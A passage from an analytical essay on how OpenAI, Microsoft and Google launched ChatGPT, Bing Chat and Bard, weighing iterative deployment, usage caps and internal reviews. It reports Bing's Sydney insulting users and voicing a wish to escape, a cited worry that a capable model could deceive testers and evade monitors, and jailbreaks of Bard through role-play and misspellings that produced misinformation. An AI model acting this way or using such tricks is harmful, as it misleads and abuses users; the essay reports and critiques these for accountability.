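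OpenAI also explained why the first fault was hard to fix. During the stage of training that rewards good answers, there was no source of truth to check against. Training the model to be more cautious led it to refuse questions it could answer. And human trainers based their example answers on what they knew, which was not the same as what the model knew.

ChatGPT came with a clear warning, and users could report bad answers and content filter errors from within the product. OpenAI was especially interested in harm that arose without anyone trying to provoke it, and ran a contest with prizes of up to $500 in API credit for useful reports. It did not restrict access to ChatGPT or say what findings would lead it to close the product or limit who could join.

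### A small stage without a limit

OpenAI's staff expected few people to use ChatGPT. Some had started a betting pool on how many users it would have in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to an account in The Atlantic quoted by Willison (2023). ChatGPT passed a million users in five days. The Irish Times (2025), reviewing Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, reports that the infrastructure team had set up the servers for 100,000 simultaneous users, which it considered generous, but they crashed. Two months after launch, ChatGPT had 100 million users.

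The guesses suggest that OpenAI was sincere in presenting the launch as a modest research exercise. But OpenAI had only predicted the number of users, not limited it. It could have stopped registrations at 100,000, just as it had kept developers waiting for GPT-3. Without a cap, ChatGPT had at least ten times as many users within a week as the highest guess, and the public had in effect moved it to the next stage before anyone at OpenAI could decide whether it should.

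The number of users affected what the company could learn as well as the harm it risked. Suppose one user in 100 sends a report each week. A release to 100,000 people produces 1,000 reports, which a small team could read, while a release to 100 million produces a million. More users will turn up rarer faults, but the company needs enough people to find those faults among the reports, and it had planned for far fewer users. Many employees who weren't directly involved, including some in safety roles, did not realise the launch had happened.

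By March 2023, OpenAI had updated ChatGPT several times in response to what it saw. MIT Technology Review, as quoted by Willison (2023), described how researchers set one chatbot to attack another and added the successful attacks to ChatGPT's training data, to make it harder for users to get the assistant to break its rules.

In mid-January 2023 OpenAI opened a waitlist for developers who wanted to pay to add ChatGPT to their own products, although members of the public could already use it without waiting. The company was also raising money when it launched ChatGPT, and in January Microsoft announced a further investment of as much as $10 billion. OpenAI told Kahn that the timing was a coincidence. The staff's low expectations for ChatGPT make that fairly believable, but they don't explain why OpenAI left registration open once the user numbers were clear.

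### The argument for iterative deployment

In the launch post OpenAI called ChatGPT the latest step in its "iterative deployment" of AI systems, meaning that it releases successive systems and uses what it learns from each to make the next one safer. It gave a fuller defence in March 2025, in OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers cannot foresee every use or fault of an AI system from theory and laboratory tests, so they have to observe it in the real world.
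2. AI improves through a series of increasingly useful systems, without a sudden jump from toys to machines that change the world.
3. Because each system resembles the one before, lessons from the present one will help to make the next one safe.
4. People and institutions also need time to adjust, and they adjust better to a series of small changes than to a single large one.
5. Releasing systems as they improve therefore makes AI safer, as long as the risks of each release are acceptable.

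The first step is the best supported. GPT-3's users surprised OpenAI. Later, a GPT-4o update and a long-running model in 2026 also surprised it, with faults that appeared only in use. The argument depends most on the second step. OpenAI wrote that it had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people at all cognitive tasks, to arrive as a single break with the past. On that view, present systems are mainly useful for practising caution. OpenAI's newer view is that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

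ChatGPT fits the argument poorly. The model behind it belonged to a series that had finished training in early 2022, and OpenAI had used much the same methods on InstructGPT, an earlier model it offered to developers, so the technical step was small. But the number and kind of people using the technology changed enormously within days, and schools, among others, had no time to prepare. The fourth step of the argument depends on gradual change in how people use models, which gradual progress in the models does not guarantee.

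OpenAI wrote that if the risks of a model became unacceptable, it might test the model in a controlled setting, limit it to trusted users, or release only tools that the model had helped to make. It later limited GPT-5.6 to trusted users.

Altman (2026) restated the policy of iterative deployment that April in *Our principles*, which sets out five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He placed the policy under resilience and stressed its fourth step, that society has to understand and absorb each level of AI capability before the next, "and that requires time". He added that this was not OpenAI's only safety strategy, and that he expected periods when the company would have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems before going further.

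In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce how much it published, a sentence it quoted when it withheld GPT-2. It also worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with too little time for precautions. Altman's principles contain no comparable warning about a race. The main danger he describes is that a few companies will control superintelligence, and his remedy is to put general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible".

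OpenAI's Charter and its 2026 principles don't strictly conflict, since a company can offer a hosted product to everyone while publishing little about how it works. But withholding a model, which under the Charter was a precaution that mainly disadvantaged other researchers, under the 2026 principles also denies people power that OpenAI says they ought to have. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out that wide access also suits OpenAI commercially, and that Altman did not mention having many competing providers as another way to spread power.

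Neither document would settle whether to launch a particular chatbot. The closest to a rule is Altman's promise, under the empowerment principle, to err on the side of caution when uncertain and to relax restrictions as evidence comes in. Applied to ChatGPT in 2022, that promise would have favoured capping the number of users at first and raising the cap later. But Altman also reserved the right to change the principles, and promised to be open about when and why OpenAI did so.

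### The dispute over GPT-2's history

In its 2025 statement, OpenAI used GPT-2 as an example of its old way of thinking, which expected AGI to arrive suddenly and so treated present systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". Miles Brundage, who had helped to plan the GPT-2 release and later led OpenAI's policy research, accused the company of rewriting history, as Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. Brundage said that the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, because OpenAI had published the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. He said that no part of the release had depended on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly.

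His larger complaint was about the burden of proof. If OpenAI treats the caution over GPT-2 as a mistake, he argued, anyone who raises a concern in future will need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and without it the company will "just keep shipping".

The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage. OpenAI justified withholding GPT-2 by citing fake news, impersonation and spam, and did not mention AGI arriving suddenly. But his account slightly oversimplifies the staged release, which developed from OpenAI's initial caution. In February 2019 OpenAI said that it was not releasing the full model and would discuss its strategy again in six months. It did not announce a sequence of model sizes, and MIT Technology Review described the staged release in May as a revised stance. By November OpenAI was calling it the "original" plan.

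OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's questions about the criticism. Altman came close to answering them in his principles, where he called the fear of releasing GPT-2 "a misplaced worry" but said that it had led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment. He thus agrees with Brundage that GPT-2 is part of the history of the present policy, but disagrees that the caution was justified.

"Misplaced" seems too strong. The full model apparently did little harm, but OpenAI could not have known that in February 2019, and it found out partly by releasing smaller versions first. A nine-month delay was reasonable given what OpenAI learned. Critics of the delay can fairly reply that the smaller releases could not have shown what a government might do with the full model, and that OpenAI published it without knowing.

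### Whether lessons from weak systems carry over

In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticized the second and third steps of the argument. He agreed that releasing models gradually was a good policy for the time being, with proper precautions. But he objected that AI development includes "phase changes", points at which safety measures that used to work stop working or no longer fit the threat. He thought that several of OpenAI's own models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, had plausibly been phase changes.

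Mowshowitz's worst case is that the same advance makes a model more dangerous and defeats the safeguards. Suppose a developer trains a model to behave well, tests it, and monitors it in use. With a weak model, these are separate defences, and another will probably catch a fault that one misses. A model capable enough to deceive its testers might also evade the monitors, so the defences would fail together. Years of experience with weaker models would then have made the developer confident in safeguards that had never been tested against a model capable of such deception.

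He also argued that a developer who waits to see harm will respond too late if capabilities are growing exponentially. He thought iterative deployment was worthwhile only if the developer used it "in part to figure out when to stop". He therefore preferred hosted releases, where the developer can still switch the model off. With GPT-2, OpenAI kept control only of the sizes it had not yet published.

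Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models often and changes little each time. He doubted that OpenAI's successive systems would always be so similar. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute objected that gradual release can expose people to harmful behaviour before the developer has dealt with it, and called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public".

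OpenAI had anticipated some of this. In the 2025 statement, it said that insights from earlier models were "useful but not definitive" for later ones, that it looked for safety methods that would improve as models became more capable, and that it would test systems before and after release. These qualifications are sensible, but they weaken the argument. If lessons from one model may not apply to the next, a good record with the first is only modest evidence that the second is safe to release, and much more depends on testing before launch and on how much the first stage limits access.

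They also don't meet Mowshowitz's condition. OpenAI referred readers to its Preparedness Framework, its rules for assessing severe risks, for the criteria a model must meet before release. It did not name a result from public use that would make it hold back the next model, either in that statement or in the 2026 principles. In August 2019 it had at least said that misuse of one version of GPT-2 could delay the next.

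## Microsoft's preview of Bing Chat in 2023

One of Microsoft's chatbots had already failed in public before the company added OpenAI's technology to its Bing search engine in February 2023. In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, an experimental chatbot that talked with people on Twitter. Tay began using racial slurs and called feminism a "cancer", and Microsoft took it offline in less than 24 hours, according to *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* (Matsakis, 2023). That Friday, the company's head of research, Peter Lee, said Microsoft was "deeply sorry for the unintended offensive and hurtful tweets", according to *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016).

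Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, later called Tay a catalyst. He said Microsoft remained convinced that AI would be enormously important but "had to go solve all of these problems" to avoid repeating its mistakes. Mollman (2023) quotes him in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, an article about how Microsoft's next chatbot behaved.

### The rules Microsoft wrote after Tay

In 2017 Microsoft set up Aether, a committee of researchers, engineers and policy experts that helped write the six AI principles the company adopted in 2018. Microsoft lists them as fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Like Google's principles of the same year, they are too broad to show whether a particular chatbot should launch.

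Microsoft then turned them into instructions for its product teams, the Responsible AI Standard. Microsoft (2022) published the second version that June, eight months before the Bing launch. Among other things, a team had to:

- assess the system's likely effects on people and society, get reviewers' approval before development started, and update the assessment before each new release stage;
- define safe and reliable behaviour, set acceptable error rates, and test the system against them before release;
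- list the failures it could predict, and either design them out or prepare a fallback;
- write a plan for failures it had not predicted, including how long it would take to withdraw the system everywhere;
- give customers and the general public ways to report problems, decide how often to review the reports, and make sure customer service knew how to respond.

This is much closer to a launch rule than anything in Google's principles. But each team set its own target error rates, and missing them did not automatically stop a release. The team had to reconsider what the system was for and update its documentation. Under some of the Standard's goals, it could instead agree with its reviewers on a plan to manage the shortfall until it could be fixed.

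Microsoft did prepare for Bing Chat. Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, told Chambers that the company received "an exciting new model" from OpenAI in the summer of 2022 and immediately had testers explore what it could and could not do. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote that researchers, policy experts and engineers had studied the potential harms and built new ways to measure them.

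### The first ten days

Microsoft launched the new Bing "in preview" on 7 February (Microsoft, 2023). Anyone could try sample queries and join a waitlist for the full product, which included a chat window. Microsoft said it wanted "critical feedback required to improve our models as we scale". It could use the waitlist to limit the number of users, a control that OpenAI had not used for ChatGPT. But on the same day, before it had any results to justify an expansion, Microsoft said it would extend the preview to millions of people in the coming weeks.

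Users did not know which model they were testing. When OpenAI unveiled GPT-4 in March, Microsoft confirmed that the preview had been running an early version of that model for five weeks, GeekWire reported.

At first Microsoft put no limit on the length of a conversation. Within about a week, people who had come off the waitlist were posting hostile replies from the chatbot. The programmer Simon Willison used one of its lines, "I will not harm you unless you harm me first", as the heading for his account of them. In *Bing*, Willison (2023) also pointed out that Microsoft's launch demonstration had been full of errors.

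The best-known conversation was with Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times. The chatbot wrote that its name was Sydney, which was Microsoft's code name for it, and that it wanted to escape the search engine. It also told Roose that it loved him and that his marriage was unhappy. The newspaper put the story on its front page.

Microsoft reported on the preview's first seven days in *The new Bing & Edge*, a series of posts for people in the preview. The preview had testers in 169 countries, and 71% of the ratings for AI-powered answers were a "thumbs up". Some people were using chat for "social entertainment", which Microsoft said it had not fully envisioned, and a few had talked to it for two hours. Microsoft said that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or in the wrong tone.

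The 71% figure is weak evidence about that fault because it covers only answers to searches that users chose to rate. Someone who gets a good recipe gives a thumbs up, whatever the chatbot would have written 20 messages later. The number of countries is also less reassuring than it seems, because a fault that depends on conversation length can appear in any of them.

### Why long conversations went wrong

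Microsoft offered two explanations: a very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes matched the user's tone. The company presented both as beliefs and published no experiment testing them, but they fit how language models work.

Each time a user sends a message, the model receives the developer's instructions and the conversation so far, and writes a continuation. The instructions may make up most of that text in the first exchange, but by the twentieth the conversation may be far longer than the instructions. If the last few replies were angry, the model is likely to write another angry one, because arguments in its training text tend to continue as arguments. One bad reply therefore makes the next more likely, and a user who objects to it adds more hostile text.

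Short tests miss this because they stop before the replies start to drift. Longer tests are much harder to do thoroughly. If a tester can choose among ten kinds of message at each turn, there are ten possible conversations of one message, 100,000 of five messages, and a million billion of 15. A team could try all of the one-message conversations and a fair sample of the five-message ones, but hardly any of those with 15. Testers who think to concentrate on arguments and emotional subjects can narrow the search.

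On 17 February, Microsoft limited each conversation to five turns and each user to 50 turns a day, where a turn is one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, and Bing cleared the earlier exchange. In the announcement, also part of *The new Bing & Edge*, the company said that the vast majority of users found what they wanted within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

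A cap on conversation length helps only if the risk rises as a conversation goes on. If every reply carried the same risk, a user would see as many faults in ten conversations of five replies as in one conversation of 50. The cap works mainly by clearing the conversation, so the model no longer builds on its own angry replies. It also makes it harder for a user to weaken the model's restrictions gradually, but it does not prevent a false answer to the first question.

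If a million people had each held one conversation without a cap, the one per cent that reached 50 messages would still have been about 10,000 conversations. Microsoft's assurance that most users would never see the fault was probably true, but it would have done little to reassure those who did.

### Raising the limit

The cap also stopped Microsoft from seeing how the chatbot behaved in long conversations. To find out whether its improvements had worked, Microsoft had to allow longer conversations again, which it did in steps.

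| Date in 2023 | Turns per conversation | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | No limit | No limit |
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| The following week | 6 | 60 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| Later | 15 | 150 |

Users had complained about the cap, and when Microsoft first raised it, the company said it wanted to bring back longer chats, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. Microsoft also planned to test letting users choose a tone, from "Precise" to "Creative", according to its post *The new Bing and Edge*. When the limit reached ten chats per session, Microsoft vice-president Yusuf Mehdi wrote that engineers' steady progress had given the company "confidence to expand the testing", Digital Trends reported. Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* reported the next increase.

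This part of the preview most resembled an experiment. Microsoft had found a fault, restricted the feature that caused it, changed the product, and then gradually relaxed the restriction. It could have tightened the limit again if the hostile replies had returned. But it did not say what rate of bad replies would justify raising the limit, and its announcements of the limit and the first increases gave no count of hostile replies before or after, so outsiders could not verify the progress.

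The later increases probably affected few people. In *The New Bing and Edge*, a post about the first month, Mehdi reported more than 45 million chats and an average of roughly three per session, or about 15 million sessions. Most of those were presumably well below even the first cap.

Microsoft never visibly slowed the growth in users. By 22 February, five days after it imposed the turn limit, it had let more than a million people off the waitlist and was adding more every day, according to *The new Bing preview experience arrives on Bing and Edge Mobile apps* (2023). Microsoft also announced in that post that the preview was coming to phones and Skype. It could have used the waitlist to hold numbers down while engineers worked on the fault, but it relied on the turn limit instead. That was defensible if the limit worked as well as the company believed. On 4 May, Microsoft (2023) called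 the preview "critical to our success" and to its ability to offer the product to more people.

### The complaints from India

On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user in India named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum about a rude chatbot called Sydney. Gupta wrote that it had turned hostile after being compared with a robot named Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, the chatbot replied, "You are alone and powerless. You are irrelevant and doomed." *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023) quotes another of its replies, "I do not learn or change from your feedback".

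Another user wrote that the bot should be removed or "fixed completely". A customer service representative did not seem to know what the thread was about and asked, "Is this regarding a Bing issue?" In a 5 December transcript reported by Futurism, the chatbot insisted that Parag Agrawal was still chief executive of Twitter and accused a user who disagreed of spreading disinformation.

Neither Fortune, which published Mollman's article, nor Futurism could verify the transcripts. They are probably genuine, since a forger would have had to invent both the code name and the style of abuse months before either became widely known. Ben Schmidt, a data specialist who drew attention to the thread in February, thought Microsoft had also tried the chatbot in Indonesia.

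Microsoft replied that Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature "based on earlier models", which it had begun testing in India in late 2020. It said the lessons from that testing had informed the new Bing. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, wrote that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero" complaints of this kind. He later conceded that the team's analysis seemed to have overlooked a few.

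These replies are hard to reconcile. Microsoft may well have learned useful things from the tests in India, such as which features people used, but it evidently did not learn that the chatbot insulted people, although users had said so on its website. Matsakis also criticised the company for not disclosing the tests at first, because she thought its principle of transparency required at least that.

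### The dispute over the safety board

The tests became more controversial in June 2024. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board, and Microsoft says the two companies established its processes in 2021. The board was supposed to review models that crossed certain capability thresholds before their "first release or downstream deployment", and Microsoft gives GPT-4 as an example of a model the board reviewed.

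Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, told the New York Times that some OpenAI employees believed a version of Bing tested in India in 2022 contained GPT-4, which had not yet been released. He had heard that Microsoft ran the test without the board's approval. He said the board found out through reports of Bing acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

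Microsoft at first denied that the tests in India had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. Frank Shaw, a spokesman, said that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the board had approved it. The NZ Herald carried the story with this denial. The updated article by Roose (2024) reports that Microsoft looked again after publication and reversed its position. Shaw now said that Bing had run a small trial that "mixed in results from an early version" of what became GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand but had approved them later.

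OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, responded to the employees' broader criticisms by saying that the company was proud of its safety record and believed in its "scientific approach to addressing risk". Her statement in the article did not address the test in India. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, the test was one of the red flags that led OpenAI's board to briefly dismiss Sam Altman in 2023.

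Microsoft's second statement confirms that the trial took place and that nobody on the safety board reviewed it first. It does not establish whether the board knew about the strange behaviour and let the release continue; the evidence for that is Kokotajlo's account. It is also unclear which model insulted Gupta, because the trial mixed early GPT-4 results with others. If it was GPT-4, Microsoft had a direct warning about the model it was going to release. If it was an older model, the warning was less direct, but Microsoft should still have checked GPT-4 for the same kind of fault, which appeared in both models.

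The trial may have gone unreviewed because it was described as "small". A company can reasonably give a trial with a few users less scrutiny than a worldwide launch, since it can hurt fewer people. But someone still has to examine the results before the next stage. The board could not have done that for a trial it did not know about, and approving a trial afterwards does not protect the people who took part.

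### Whether only the public could have found the fault

Scott told Roose that he welcomed the public discussion and that things like the conversation with Sydney would be "impossible to discover in the lab". Mehdi told Axios that month, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, later criticised this approach as testing products "in the wild" on their users.

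The complaints from India partly support Microsoft's case for testing with the public. Gupta was an ordinary user, and nothing Microsoft has published shows that its internal testers had found the same fault. But Gupta found it 11 weeks before the launch, in a much more limited test. Microsoft could have learned from the forum that its chatbot could become hostile to a user, without releasing it to a million people in 169 countries.

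Even "impossible to discover in the lab" seems too strong. Provoking the chatbot took time and persistence, which a company can pay testers for. Google had already hired people to provoke LaMDA, and a few testers told to argue with Sydney for two hours would probably have got similar results. OpenAI had warned Microsoft that it might take time to reduce inaccurate and strange responses, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Siasat Daily's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*. That warning was fairly general and would not by itself have led Microsoft to look at long conversations.

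The public preview was better than paid testing at showing how people would use the chatbot. Testers paid to argue with Sydney could not have told Microsoft that about 1% of conversations would run to 50 messages, or that people would use a search engine for company and entertainment. Microsoft needed those findings to judge how common the fault would be and how much inconvenience a message cap would cause. It could have collected them from a smaller preview, expanding it only after fixing the problem.

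Microsoft could easily have missed a few forum posts among feedback from several countries, and the posts look much more important now than they would have in November 2022. Matsakis was willing to forgive executives for not reading them, but thought they should have known from Tay and other chatbots what might happen. The oversight is harder to excuse because the Standard required teams to plan how they would monitor each feedback channel and to prepare customer service for complaints. Microsoft imposed the five-turn limit 86 days after Gupta's post, but only ten days after the launch. The limit did not require a better model, so Microsoft could have started the preview with a limit in place, as Google did with Bard in March.

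## Google's release of Bard as an experiment

Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft unveiled the new Bing. In *An important next step on our AI journey*, Pichai (2023) called Bard an "experimental conversational AI service" based on LaMDA and said that trusted testers would try it before the public did. Google therefore chose the "experimental" label before those testers had reported anything.

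Search Engine Land's *Alternative facts?* recounts that Bard made a mistake about the James Webb Space Telescope in its first demonstration, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost $100 billion in market value. At a staff meeting on 2 March, employees asked what had gone wrong. Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, replied that Bard had not launched yet. Pichai said that when it did, "we'll make clear it's an experimental product" (Elias, 2023, *Google execs tell employees in testy all-hands meeting*).

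### The launch of 21 March

On 21 March, Google opened Bard to people in the United States and the United Kingdom who signed up for a waitlist. In *Try Bard and share your feedback*, Google vice-presidents Hsiao and Collins (2023) called it an "early experiment" and said the next critical step in improving it was to get feedback from more people.

Bard ran on a "lightweight" version of LaMDA. According to *Google Bard*, a history of the model, Google had explained in February that the smaller model needed less computing power, so it could serve more users and bring in more feedback. That reason is sensible but unrelated to safety. Smaller versions of LaMDA had scored lower on grounding in Google's tests, but Hsiao and Collins did not give the size or scores of Bard's model. SecurityInfoWatch's *Google launches Bard, its answer to ChatGPT* reported that Google would not share many details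 of how Bard worked.

The launch post described several safeguards. Users often saw a few drafts of an answer and could choose between them. A "Google it" button opened the search engine so they could check Bard's answers. From the first day, Google capped the number of exchanges in a conversation, and a pop-up notice warned that Bard was an experiment and would not always get everything right. Hsiao and Collins also included an example of a mistake, in which Bard gave the wrong scientific name for the ZZ plant when asked for easy indoor plants.

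James Manyika, the senior vice-president who had warned about chatbots in December, wrote an overview of Bard to go with the launch. According to Google's *3 emerging practices for responsible generative AI*, the cap was meant to protect quality and accuracy and to discourage people from treating Bard as a person. Before the launch, hundreds of employees had volunteered to try to make Bard break Google's rules. Testing had also shown that some replies could make Bard sound human, so Google restricted the chatbot's use of the word "I".

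Google also put Bard on a separate website from its search engine, as Fortune (2023) reported on launch day. Krawczyk had told employees that "Bard is not search", though he admitted, "we can't stop users from trying to use it like search." This was a weakness in the plan, because the people most likely to try a Google chatbot were used to typing questions into Google and believing the results.

### Which principles the safeguards could serve

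Hsiao and Collins wrote that the work on Bard was "guided by our AI Principles", but they did not say which safeguard served which principle. At the end of the year, Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) listed the feedback buttons, the "Google it" button, the links for reporting problems and the controls over stored conversations under the fourth principle, accountability to people. The table's other matches between safeguards and principles are inferences from the wording of the principles.

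| Safeguard | Principle it could serve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Waitlist and two countries | Safety, which includes testing "in constrained environments" | Google announced no limit on the number of users |
| Cap on exchanges | Safety, which includes being "appropriately cautious" | No effect on a false first answer |
| Restricted use of "I" | Safety | People can grow attached to a chatbot that never says "I" |
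| Several drafts | Social benefit, which includes accurate information | All the drafts may contain the same error |
| "Google it" button | Accountability, and accurate information | Useful only to someone who doubts the answer |
| "Experiment" notice | Accountability, which includes explanations | Makes no answer more accurate |
| Feedback buttons and links | Accountability, which includes chances to give feedback | Users cannot report an error they have not noticed |
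| Controls over stored conversations | Accountability, and privacy | No effect on personal data in the model's training text |
| Attacks by staff of varied backgrounds | Safety, and avoiding unfair bias | Google published no results |

The seven principles are so broad that almost any sensible feature would match one of them, so the matches are weak evidence that the principles shaped the product. The principle on bias has the poorest match. No feature that users could see addressed bias, and Google acknowledged in its launch post that stereotypes "sometimes show up" in what language models write.

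Google left much of the accuracy checking to users. Someone who asks Bard about a drug dose and gets a confident answer has little reason to press the "Google it" button. Bard's drafts could have helped a little, since three drafts with three different doses would make most people suspicious. But Google presented them as a choice of starting points for writing, not as a way to spot errors.

### Readiness scores and the overruled evaluation

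Two investigations in April 2023 described how Google had reached its decision. Bloomberg's account, carried by Insurance Journal as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), drew on interviews with 18 current and former employees and on internal documents. The New York Times article, carried by Communications Today as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, relied on 15 current and former employees of Google and Microsoft and on documents from both companies.

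According to Bloomberg's sources, Google's leaders declared a "code red" in December 2022, after ChatGPT's success. Employees said the leaders decided that the public might forgive the faults of new products as long as the company called them "experiments", but Bloomberg did not quote a document in which the leaders said this. Pichai's remark in March is consistent with the employees' account, but also with an honest wish to warn people.

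That month Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, called a meeting of the group responsible for upholding the AI Principles. Google scored its products in several categories to judge whether they were ready for release. In some, such as child safety, a product still had to reach 100%. Gennai suggested that fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, might not need 99%. "We might be at 80, 85 percent, or something", she said, and that could be enough for a launch.

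These scores resembled a launch rule, but Bloomberg did not report how Google calculated them or what Bard scored, so it is hard to know what 85% would have meant. It could mean that 15 of every 100 test replies were biased, which would be alarming, or that a team had completed 85 of 100 items on a checklist, which might not be. The timing is more informative, because Gennai raised the idea of a lower pass mark when Google was already in a hurry to launch. Some compromise on fairness may have been reasonable on any schedule, since people disagree about what counts as bias and no chatbot will satisfy everyone. But Gennai's argument was that Google might not have time to wait for perfection.

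Employees who tried Bard before the launch found serious faults. One called it "a pathological liar". Another reported that Bard regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would have led to a crash, and a third said its answers on scuba diving could have killed someone. In February an employee posted a message that began "Bard is worse than useless". Nearly 7,000 people viewed it, and many agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong. Google had asked all its staff to spend a few hours rewriting Bard's wrong answers, so it may have fixed some of these faults by 21 March. Some employees, however, thought Bard was safer than its competitors.

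In March two reviewers on Gennai's team recommended that Google block the release. According to the Times's sources, Gennai removed the recommendation from their evaluation and played down the severity of the risks. She disputed part of this, telling the Times that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and had "actually added more risks and harms". She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone and that she had passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who "determined it was appropriate to move forward for a limited experimental launch". The conditions were further training, stronger guardrails and suitable disclaimers.

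It is hard to tell from outside whether the edited document was harsher or milder than the original. But the more relevant reason Gennai gave the Times was that Bard was an experiment, so it was not the reviewers' place to weigh in on whether to proceed. If so, calling Bard an experiment both warned the public and took away the reviewers' say in whether it should launch.

Bard's waitlist had no announced limit, and Google still called the product an experiment when it opened access to most of the world seven weeks later. Lighter review might be reasonable for a very small trial, but calling Bard an experiment did not keep its release small. The people who wanted to launch Bard could also choose the label, which in effect let them choose how much review it got.

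Bloomberg's sources said most ethics reviews at Google were voluntary. By the end of 2023, Google said it reviewed all its generative AI projects against its AI principles and had carried out more than 500 reviews that year, over twice as many as in 2022. Both accounts may be right, since the practice could have changed during the year. Google emphasised what reviewers ask teams to add, such as extra safety filters, and did not say how many projects they stopped.

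### A test with 100 false narratives

Two weeks after the launch, the non-profit Center for Countering Digital Hate tested how easily people could get Bard to write falsehoods. For *Misinformation on Bard, Google's new AI chat* (2023), its researchers drew up 100 false and potentially harmful claims on nine themes, including vaccines, climate change, the war in Ukraine and antisemitism. They spent up to 15 minutes on each claim, then recorded one prompt and reply. They marked the result as a fail if Bard produced the falsehood without a disclaimer, as mixed if it added a disclaimer, and as a pass if it never produced the falsehood.

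Bard produced 96 of the 100 narratives, 78 of them without any caveat. It failed on all ten climate claims and 19 of 20 conspiracy theories, but on only five of ten claims about vaccines and five of ten about racism. In one reply, it wrote a 227-word monologue that denied the Holocaust and included invented evidence.

When the researchers asked simple questions about these subjects, Bard usually refused or disagreed. Its safeguards failed when the researchers asked it to play a character or changed the spelling of a word. *With the right prompts Google's Bard can easily jump its guardrails* (Prakash, 2023) describes a prompt for a fantasy novel in which a government invents an illness called "C0v1d". Bard wrote that the illness was fake and that this "has been hidden from the public for years".

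Google told Prakash that Bard was at an early stage and could sometimes give "inaccurate or inappropriate" results. It said that it would act against hateful or dangerous content, that its policies prohibited using Bard to misinform others, and that users' attempts to push Bard's limits would help improve it. In this statement, Google did not dispute the Center's figures. Its point about policies is fairly weak, because terms of use will not deter someone who wants to spread propaganda.

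The figure of 78 out of 100 counts the claims on which researchers succeeded at least once in up to 15 minutes of trying, not the share of prompts on which Bard failed. For example, if a researcher tried 15 prompts on each claim and each prompt had an independent 10% chance of working, the researcher would succeed on about 79% of the claims, since 1 − 0.9¹⁵ is roughly 0.79. A chatbot that usually resisted could therefore have produced almost the same result as one that hardly resisted. The Center gave the time limit but not the number of prompts, so readers cannot tell from its figures which kind of chatbot Bard was.

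The test also could not measure how often Bard misled people who asked it sincere questions. Someone who asks for a speech by a fictional conspiracy theorist is not misled by it, but may mislead others by posting it as fact. The Center did not run the same test on other chatbots. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, got misinformation from Bard on 76 of 100 prompts, and from the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT on all 100 false narratives it tried. If NewsGuard ran the two tests in the same way, Bard may have been somewhat harder to misuse than its main competitor.

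The test still matters because it showed that a person with no special skills could usually get past Bard's safeguards within 15 minutes, and a propagandist would be willing to spend longer. Google's hundreds of volunteers had tried to do much the same thing before the launch. Either they missed these tricks, which seems unlikely for something as familiar as role-play, or Google knew about them and launched anyway.

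The Center quoted Google's 2018 promise to proceed only where the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks". A count of false narratives cannot show that Google broke this promise, because it does not measure Bard's benefits or how many people Bard harmed. Imran Ahmed, the Center's chief executive, made the more practical demand that Google fix Bard "before Bard is rolled out at scale".

### From two countries to more than 230

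Google removed the waitlist five weeks later. It widened access to Bard in several steps and published rather different evidence at each one.

| Date | Step | What Google published |
|---|---|---|
| 21 March 2023 | Waitlist in the US and UK | Known faults, with an example; no test results |
| 10 May 2023 | No waitlist; over 180 countries and territories | A technical report on the new model, PaLM 2; no results from Bard's first users |
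| 13 July 2023 | EU and Brazil; more than 40 languages | New privacy notices and controls; no impact assessment |
| December 2023 | Switch to the Gemini Pro model | A trial system card for Bard |
| 8 February 2024 | New name, Gemini, and a paid version | An updated technical report; news of outside red teaming |

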